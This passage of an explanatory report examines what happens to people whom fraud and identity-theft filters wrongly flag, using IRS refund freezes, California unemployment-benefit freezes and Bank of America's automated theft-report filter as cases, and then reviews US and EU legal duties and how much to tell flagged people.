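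A similar test of behavioural scoring would take longer, because volunteers would need to use their accounts for weeks before the system had a baseline. Researchers would also need about 3,800 legitimate logins from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 2 and 3 percent. They would need more if the logins came from the same few people. Large services already have enough logins but often lack demographic data, which they could ask a sample of users to volunteer.

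## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged

A wrongly flagged taxpayer may not know that the government has frozen her refund. If she never responds, the government treats her silence as a sign that a thief filed her return.

### From the flag to the refund

The route back is best documented for US tax refunds. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund*, a study in its 2024 report to Congress, describes what happens after an identity theft filter selects a return:

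1. The IRS freezes the refund and sends one letter asking the filer to verify her identity. Until late 2020 it sent two, but it dropped the second during the pandemic, when paper was short and fraud was rising.
2. The filer verifies her identity online, by phone or at a tax office.
3. If she succeeds, the IRS finishes processing the return and releases the refund, generally within 21 days.
4. If she does not respond, the IRS presumes that a thief filed the return and takes no further action. It eventually archives the return, usually at least a year after the return was due.

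Honest people can fail to verify their identity because they don't know they have to. Some have moved, and the IRS destroys verification letters that come back as undeliverable. When the Taxpayer Advocate Service and an IRS office looked into why people verify late, many said they had never received the letter. The IRS now mentions the need to verify in its online refund tracker, but this helps only people who check it.

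Others prove their identity only after a long delay. For tax year 2020, the IRS accepted 49,510 returns as legitimate after it had archived them for lack of a response. Those filers took 18 months on average to verify their identity. The IRS has said that clearing a false positive takes six weeks on average, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service calls that figure misleading because many people need months to complete verification.

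The verification phone line received 2.4 million calls in the 2026 filing season, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Staff answered 19 percent of them, after an average wait of 20 minutes. If every call had the same chance of being answered, a taxpayer would need about five calls on average to reach a person, and about a third of callers would still not have reached anyone after five calls.

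The problem predates 2026. The IRS's "level of service" on the line was between 12.6 and 31 percent in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, and Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* gives 29 percent for the 2025 season. Level of service differs slightly from the share of calls answered, so the line may not have got worse by a full ten points in 2026. But the IRS started the 2026 season with 27 percent fewer employees than a year earlier, and its identity theft filters flagged 2.6 million returns, up from 2.1 million.

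Separate filters flagged another 896,000 returns in 2026 for suspected fraud other than identity theft. Filers need different evidence to answer each suspicion, so someone the IRS suspects of inventing wages can prove her identity and still not get her refund.

About 1.1 million taxpayers whose returns were suspended for any reason received their refunds later than normal, after an average wait of about five and a half weeks. This average excludes everyone who was still waiting.

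### Letters to people who had stayed silent

The Taxpayer Advocate Service checked whether people who never answered the IRS's letter were really thieves by searching the frozen 2020 returns for those that looked legitimate. To qualify, filers had to have wages on record from an employer, have claimed no more than $100 above the tax the employer had withheld, and have claimed a refund the following year without triggering the identity theft filters.

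More than 88,000 people met these and other criteria. Their median income was below $7,500 and their median refund was about $1,800, so a typical refund was worth roughly three months' income. Together they had claimed over $500 million.

In December 2023, the Taxpayer Advocate Service wrote to nearly 4,000 of these taxpayers, chosen at random within each state and income band, and offered to help them verify their identity. It sent a second letter about a month later. The other 84,000 or so served as the control group. By December 2024, 7.2 percent of the people who got letters had verified their identity, compared with 3.1 percent of the controls, and 4.4 percent had received their refunds, compared with 2.2 percent of the controls.

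The two groups had verified at almost the same rate before the letters went out, so the letters very probably caused the difference of about 160 people. About 2,600 people in the control group also proved their identity roughly three years after filing, without any letter from the Taxpayer Advocate Service. The IRS had presumed they were all thieves after they initially did not respond.

The study does not show who the remaining 93 percent were. Some may have been honest people who never received the offer, since about 1,100 had changed address or had their letter returned. Excluding those 1,100 raises the verification rate to about 10 percent. Others may have phoned and given up after a recorded message warned that a reply could take four weeks. Staff also closed some cases too early.

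But some of the returns may have come from thieves. More than half of these people earned so little that they probably did not have to file a return, so a thief who had someone's wage records could have filed in her name for 2020 without her noticing. The results also can't be applied to all 1.6 million archived returns from that year, because the study included only the ones most likely to be legitimate.

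The Taxpayer Advocate Service believes its second letter made a noticeable difference, because it opened over 78 percent of its cases after that letter. This is weak evidence because busy staff often recorded replies to the first letter about four weeks late, and nobody in the study received only one letter.

The people who responded had a median income of $16,300, compared with $6,700 for those who did not. According to the study, more letters may therefore do little for the poorest filers. More accurate filters would help them more. Because of the income gap, a model trained to treat non-response as identity theft could also learn to flag poorer people more often.

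The study recommended a second IRS letter after 30 to 60 days, a reminder whenever the IRS pays a refund to someone whose earlier refund is still frozen, and research into people who verify late. The IRS rejected all three, according to responses published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service. It said that it already sends a letter for each frozen refund and offers several ways to verify, and that its filters leave about 98 percent of refund returns alone. None of these points rebuts the finding that people who received further letters were more than twice as likely to verify.

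### California's frozen benefits

California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, faced a lot of real fraud in 2020. The California State Auditor (2021) found that between March and December the EDD paid about $10.4 billion on claims it later considered possibly fraudulent. In one case, more than 1,700 claims used the same address. The EDD reacted slowly and then froze accounts in bulk.

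In September 2020, Bank of America, which issued the debit cards for the benefits, sent the agency a list of over 309,000 accounts it believed were fraudulent. The agency agreed with the bank on 271,000 of them, added 73,000 of its own and told the bank to freeze all 344,000. After a public outcry in early October, the agency asked the bank to unfreeze them all, without any analysis to support the change. The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud, and insisted that the agency verify each person first.

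A consultant rated 72,000 of the frozen accounts as low risk. By 10 December, the agency had verified about 7,500 people. At that pace, verifying the low-risk accounts alone would have taken about two years. The agency had no central record of which accounts were frozen. When a legislator asked who had frozen them, its director described the freezes as "part of the Bank of America's fraud protection services". A claimant whose card had stopped working could easily have spent days calling the wrong organisation.

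At the end of December, the agency suspended payments on a second large group of claims without warning and told people to verify their identity. A fraud consultant had reviewed nearly 10 million claims and flagged 1.1 million, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature. (ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* gave a higher number at the time.) The agency confirmed 600,000 of the flagged claims as legitimate, so at least 55 percent of the flags were wrong. The people who made those legitimate claims went several weeks without benefits.

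The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that the agency should have given people 30 days to verify before it stopped paying. Many of the 600,000 wrongly flagged claimants would then have avoided an interruption in payments, but any thieves among the other 500,000 would have collected for another month. Advance notice looks like the better choice because more flags were false than true and the claimants had just lost their jobs. It would be harder to defend if 90 percent of the flags had been correct.

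Far more people lost benefits over paperwork than over a fraud score. A claim could go to manual processing because the applicant gave a middle initial but her driving licence showed the full middle name. During the pandemic, the agency disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, almost all because identity documents had not arrived or staff had not processed them in time. Meanwhile, each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1 percent of callers reached anyone.

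About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned 78 percent of the decisions. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so a smaller share of the other 3.2 million disqualifications may have been wrong. But if only a fifth were, 640,000 legitimate claims went unpaid with no appeal. The agency told the auditor that it regarded disqualifications for non-response as evidence that it had deterred fraud.

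More recent figures suggest that assumption can be misleading. The Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* reports what happened to 1,152,943 people who started an online identity check for unemployment benefits between January and September 2024. The check applied to people claiming through the agency's website, not only those with a high risk score.

| Outcome | People | Share |
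|---|---|---|
| Verified | 1,005,984 | 87.3% |
| Unsuccessful | 72,707 | 6.3% |
| Abandoned the check | 67,224 | 5.8% |
| Estimated fraud prevented | 7,028 | 0.6% |

The four groups add up exactly to the total, so the agency apparently counts the estimated frauds separately from the people who failed or gave up. That leaves almost 140,000 people who were neither verified nor classed as fraudsters, about 20 for every estimated fraud. Some may have been undetected thieves, and others may have claimed by phone or on paper. Of those who failed, 64 percent did not try the alternative, a video interview with a human reviewer.

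### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America also froze the cards of people who reported that someone had stolen their benefits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, set out the facts in its *Consent Order* (2022). The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying most of those facts.

Until September 2020, the bank's staff investigated such reports. They could compare the place of the withdrawal with the customer's home, look at footage from the cash machine or contact the customer. After a surge in reports, the bank replaced these investigations with an automated filter that used three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank concluded that no theft had occurred and froze the account. The filter works like a hand-written rule, and the order does not describe it as a learned model.

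The filter looked for a different kind of fraud than an identity risk score does. CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* explains that thieves were stealing from genuine cardholders, and that criminals who had obtained benefits were falsely reporting thefts to get more money. The bank used the filter to try to stop the false reports, but it also treated many victims as suspects.

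Until March 2021, the bank generally sent Californians who wanted to regain access to the state agency to verify their identity again, which would establish who the customer was but not who had withdrawn the cash. The agency was also unable to help most callers, resolving only 1 percent of its incoming calls in August 2020. The bank made exceptions for people whose complaints reached its executives through a legislator, a lawyer or the media.

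Many people did not know what they had to appeal. When the bank wrote to reject their reports, it did not tell them that it had also frozen their accounts. From December it sent a second letter about the freeze several days later, but some people never got one.

The CFPB counts about 188,000 reports, from over 100,000 people, that the bank wrongly rejected based on the filter's results alone. Some customers went months without benefits, and some lost their homes or cars. The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 reports it had already investigated and paid, then took the money back. It had acknowledged in an internal presentation that finding fraud would require reviewing individual accounts, which it called "unmanageable" at that volume.

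In June 2021, the federal court in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred the bank from considering the filter's results when it investigated reports from the Californians in the case. A year later, the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC (2022), the regulator of national banks, fined it another $125 million. Customers lost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.* (2022), and the bank had to compensate them. The CFPB order prohibits the bank from rejecting a theft report or freezing an account for its unemployment benefit cards solely because of an automated filter, and requires it to let Californians verify their identity at its branches.

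The dispute continues. The OCC ended its own order in June 2026 (Reg Report, *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement*, 2026). That month the bank asked the court to break up the customers' class actions, citing new evidence of benefits fraud (Perera, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*, 2026). It had also argued that it had already compensated everyone in full (American Banker, *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*).

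Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card* (2026) reports that in August the court sent the main claims of more than 100,000 Californians to trial. The court decided that a jury could find for the customers, but it did not find the bank liable. The customers could still win triple and punitive damages, according to Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), an account by their lawyers. A similar case in Nevada is also going ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

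### Legal duties in the United States

US law is most specific when money has already left an account. If a customer reports an unauthorised transfer in time, the bank has ten business days under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to investigate and answer. It can take 45 days, or 90 for some transfers such as debit card purchases in shops, if it provisionally returns the money within those ten. The bank needs a reasonable basis for rejecting the report, and the CFPB concluded that relying on a filter alone did not meet this standard.

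No comparable federal deadline covers a customer who simply cannot log in. She may be able to rely on the general ban on unfair practices in consumer finance, which the CFPB also applied to Bank of America. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The ban could cover a badly run freeze at any bank, but a customer cannot tell in advance how long a freeze must last to be unfair. The explicit ban on freezing accounts based on a filter alone binds only Bank of America.

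Applicants for credit have a clearer right to an explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles them to the specific reasons for a refusal, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the company that supplied it.

NIST's guidelines also require online identity services used by federal agencies to offer a complaints process that people can find and use, and to enable staff to overrule an automated result. Other organisations can adopt the guidelines by choice or by contract. California's benefits agency, for example, had its identity supplier reviewed against an earlier version. The guidelines concern digital identity, so they do not require the IRS to send a second letter.

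Banks also have legal reasons to block payments. Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that records of AI alerts may influence lawsuits over what a bank knew before it released a suspicious payment. A bank that worries about this may block more payments, especially if wrongly blocked customers rarely sue.

### Legal duties in the European Union

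The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human review it. Closing a bank account or stopping a benefit would very probably count as significant, but asking for a one-time code probably would not.

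A company cannot avoid these rules by buying its scores from someone else. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. The case concerned credit scores, but the reasoning should also apply to a purchased fraud score that a bank follows almost automatically.

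Payment law requires banks to monitor transactions for fraud. They must at least consider the amount, known fraud patterns, stolen login details and signs of malware. A bank that judges a remote payment low risk may skip the usual two proofs of identity if its fraud rate stays below a limit. For online card payments of up to €500, the limit is 0.01 percent of the payments' value. The law sets no matching limit on false positives, so a bank can stay below its fraud limit by interrupting more honest customers.

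The same body of law gives blocked customers some protection. A bank that blocks a card must tell the customer and give the reasons, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards. It may withhold this information if disclosure would compromise security or break another law. It must unblock or replace the card once the reasons for the block no longer apply. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which is to replace much of this law after a transition period.

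The EU's AI Act gives little extra protection to bank customers. It classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. Its right to an explanation applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, so a customer locked out by a fraud detector has to rely on the GDPR and payment law. Systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits are on the high-risk list, and a benefits filter like California's might be one of them. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list.

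### How much to tell the person who was flagged

Organisations keep their detectors secret because a thief who knows a threshold can stay below it. California law expressly allows the benefits agency to leave details of its fraud methods out of public reports. Secrecy is justified for exact thresholds and signal weights, but not for everything that organisations withheld in these cases.

Taxpayers needed to know that the IRS had frozen their refund and what would release it, but not how the filters worked. Bank of America's customers needed to know that their accounts were frozen and who could unfreeze them. A thief learns almost nothing from such a notice, because he will discover the freeze as soon as he tries to use the card. The strongest objection is to giving notice before the freeze, which lets a thief empty the account.

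Giving specific reasons is harder because they can also help fraudsters. Suppose an agency tells a claimant that it stopped her benefits because 40 other claims used her address. If she lives in a homeless shelter, she can explain this at once. Without the reason, she may send in her passport repeatedly, although nobody doubts her identity. But a gang that receives the same letter will spread its next claims over more addresses. The agency could say that it needs to confirm the claimant's address without revealing the number of claims. This would help the claimant nearly as much and the gang much less.

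The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in a 2025 case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company that ran the check had to explain in understandable terms how it had used her data, and a mathematical formula would not be enough. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

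Independent inspection can also find faults that individuals could not discover from the letters they receive. The California State Auditor had access to the benefits agency's data and reported publicly on the 344,000 frozen accounts. It sent the agency some of its findings about suspicious addresses in a confidential letter so that fraudsters could not use them.
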